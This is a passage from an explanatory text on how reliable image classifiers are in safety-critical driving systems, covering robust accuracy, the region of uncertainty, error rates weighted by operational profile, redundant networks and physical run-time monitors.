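For image classifiers, the standard repair is adversarial training, which generates new attacks throughout training and trains the network to resist them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the resulting networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a strong attack. For CIFAR-10, the attack can usually change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

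*Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten networks from this leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. The network with 70.69% ranks fifth according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the best published figure is somewhat higher. Still, the fifth-ranked network gets about three in ten pictures wrong under attack.

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary networks are. The CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares for the same attack classified 82% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, while an ordinary reference network reached 99.44%. The gap was still substantial between networks of the same design. For ImageNet, the study lists a robust network that classified 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly and 62.12% under attack.

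These figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find errors that the standard ones missed. A certified figure is a lower limit, because it counts only the pictures for which someone has proved that no allowed change causes an error.

Like the proofs described earlier, neither figure covers the space between test pictures, so an isolated region could lie just outside the small box around any picture.

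### Which errors can cause an accident?

No current method removes every error from a large image classifier, so engineers need to know which ones endanger the system that uses it. The search in the braking study, described earlier, kept only the situations in which the car was safe with an imaginary perfect classifier but not with one that was always wrong. Dreossi and colleagues call these situations the region of uncertainty. If U⁺ is the set of situations that are safe with the first classifier, and U⁻ the set that are safe with the second, the region is

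U⁺ \ U⁻

which means the situations in U⁺ that are not in U⁻. In a situation that is safe with both classifiers, errors do no harm. In one that is unsafe with both, improving the classifier won't help.

Each situation in the braking study combined a starting speed of up to 40 miles an hour with a starting distance of up to 60 metres from a stationary car. At 25 miles an hour and 40 metres, the system avoided a collision if it detected the car, but hit the car when AlexNet missed it. At the same speed and 45 metres, the researchers list a misclassification as harmless because the system avoided the collision anyway.

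Inception-v3's isolated error lies outside the region of uncertainty because the missed car was too close for the brake to use the classifier. At starting speeds of 4 miles an hour or more, the simulated car would have crashed even with a perfect classifier. Retraining could not have removed this danger, which came from starting too close.

The cow detector's errors mattered more. When the researchers ran its misclassified pictures through the driving simulator, most of them led to a collision.

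The region of uncertainty can miss some dangers, because a classifier that is always wrong isn't necessarily the worst one possible. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle either by swerving early, if the camera detects it, or by braking late, if only the radar does. The car is then safe whether the camera's classifier is always right or always wrong. But a real classifier might detect the obstacle long enough for the car to start swerving and then miss it, so that the car steers back toward the obstacle. To rule this out, engineers would have to consider every sequence of right and wrong classifications, not only the two extremes.

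### Weighting errors by how often they occur

Even among dangerous errors, some will occur daily and others perhaps never. The operational profile gives the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and calculate the probability that the next input causes an error as

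λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

where Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error if it does.

The same sum applies to broad kinds of input. Suppose a driving system encounters ordinary scenes, difficult scenes and a rare kind of scene that its network gets wrong half the time. The last two columns show what happens if the rare kind rises from 0.01% to 1% of use, replacing ordinary scenes.

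| Kind of scene | Probability of error | Share of use | Contribution | New share | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.8901 | 0.00009 |
| Difficult | 0.001 | 0.0999 | 0.00010 | 0.0999 | 0.00010 |
| Rare | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.00500 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.00024 | 1 | 0.0052 |

The total rises about 22-fold although the network is unchanged. A carmaker could cause such a shift by selling the car in a country where the rare scenes are common.

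Under the original profile, completely fixing the rare kind would remove only about a fifth of the errors, and halving the error rate on ordinary scenes would remove almost as many. Under the new profile, the same complete fix would remove 96% of the errors. The value of a repair therefore depends on where people will use the system. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues, the same group, warn that testing that ignores the profile may spend its budget on errors that hardly ever occur in use.

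Tests before the change would give little warning. A test set of 10,000 scenes drawn from the original profile would contain one rare scene on average, and there is a 37% chance it would contain none.

The same sum explains how KataGo can be both superhuman and easy to beat. Dangerous rings appear in only a tiny share of ordinary games, so a high error rate there hardly affects KataGo's results, but an attacker makes them appear in nearly every game.

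### Can anyone measure the terms of the sum?

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to an artificial problem in which every input is a point in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, small enough that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimated how often inputs would fall in each cell from the density of the data around it, and the cell's error rate by testing random points inside it. They weighted each cell's error rate by this frequency and added the results, which gave an overall error rate of 0.49%, with an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence.

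This limit looks too precise. It matches their formula only if the number they list as the estimate's variance is really its standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

The network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. If the data represent actual use, as the method assumes, both numbers should measure the same probability. The researchers attribute the gap to the network's robustness. Another likely reason is the way they handle cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct label there, so they test the network on random points in the cell and treat its most common answer as correct.

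This vote works if the errors fill a small part of the cell. If the network is wrong on 10% of the cell, the correct label wins and the method counts the errors properly. But if it is wrong on 60%, the wrong label wins and the estimated error rate is 40%. If an isolated region fills the whole cell, the estimated error rate is zero. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is a strong one if the input space has regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest that people would have to label inputs from those regions, which would first have to be found.

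With images, there are also far too many cells to test. The researchers compressed each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16, then tested only the cells with the highest estimated use. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 was 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. The estimate is higher because they also tested slightly altered versions of the images, but it is unclear how often a real camera would produce these.

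One suggestion is to test enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use, and to assume that the network is always wrong in the rest. This is cautious, but it adds a percentage point to the estimated error rate, which would be unacceptable for a car. Another is to assume that the untested cells are about as good as the tested ones. This would give a lower estimate, but an isolated region of misclassification in an untested cell would make that estimate too low.

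### How much testing would be enough?

Testing the whole system in actual use and counting failures avoids the need to estimate each term. By the 3/p rule explained earlier, the system must run for 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 340 years to complete those hours.

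Repairs make reliability harder to demonstrate. If a failure occurs after a million hours and engineers retrain the network, the new network is a different function and may fail where the old one did not. Strictly, the million hours are evidence only about the old network. Repeating the old tests can show that the new network still passes them, but not what it would have done in situations that nobody recorded. With the calendar program, a programmer can read the changed line and see that it affects only century years, whereas retraining may change every weight in a network.

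Engineers can test less if they have other evidence. For example, if they prove that the system is safe in some situations whatever the classifier does, they can leave those situations out of the testing. Without such evidence, test driving can support only modest claims about reliability.

### A second network as a backup

Engineers can combine several moderately reliable networks instead of making one extremely reliable. Suppose a car brakes if either of two networks detects an obstacle, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss one obstacle in a million. This design also causes more false alarms, because either network can trigger the brake.

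But the networks may find the same obstacles difficult. Let θ be the probability that a network trained in a certain way misses a particular obstacle, and p its average over all obstacles. If two such networks are trained separately, the probability that both miss an obstacle is

p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ from one obstacle to another. Suppose all the misses concern 0.2% of obstacles, and each network has a 50% chance of missing one of these. Each still misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same one with probability 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000. The second network has merely halved the number of misses, instead of dividing it by 1,000.

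Like an ensemble, a second network therefore helps mainly against errors that the networks don't share, and networks with different designs can still share errors. The ring attack on KataGo also worked against several other Go programs. Tseng and colleagues found that their vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it, and 78% to a version of the attacker adapted to it. They suspect that the shared cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that have the same weaknesses.

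Giving a program more time to search before it answers has a similar limit. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and more search reduces its losses. But Wang and colleagues report that their ring attacker still won 72% of games against the undefended version of KataGo when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it probably repeats many of the network's mistakes about rings.

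### Checks that don't depend on the classifier

A run-time monitor checks a condition while a system operates and switches to a simpler, safer procedure if the condition is violated. Dreossi and colleagues suggest combining retraining with this kind of safeguard, though they don't test one. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can miss an isolated error, as explained above, but a monitor that checks physical quantities doesn't need to detect the error itself.

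For example, a car with speed v and constant deceleration a needs a distance of

v²/(2a)

to stop. At 25 miles an hour (11.2 metres a second) and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres. If radar measures the distance to the car ahead, the monitor can brake before the distance falls below that limit, whatever the camera's network reports. The emergency system that stopped Motional's car for the cyclist was likewise separate from the planner.

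A second sensor helps only if the system acts on its readings in time. The simulated car in the braking study had a radar that covered the last 30 metres, yet it crashed when AlexNet missed a car 40 metres away. According to the formula, 30 metres should have been plenty at that speed, so the weakness was probably in how the braking system used the radar.

Rare errors also make it hard to measure how reliable a monitor is. If a network fails once in 10,000 inputs and the monitor catches a share c of those failures, the combined system fails on a fraction 0.0001 × (1 − c) of inputs. To reach one failure in a million, c must be 99%. If engineers know of ten errors and the monitor catches all ten, they can be 95% confident only that c is above 74%. To show with the same confidence that c is above 99%, they need about 300 known errors, and the monitor must catch them all. The known errors must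 also resemble those that will occur in use, but the sample leaves out errors in isolated regions that nobody has found.
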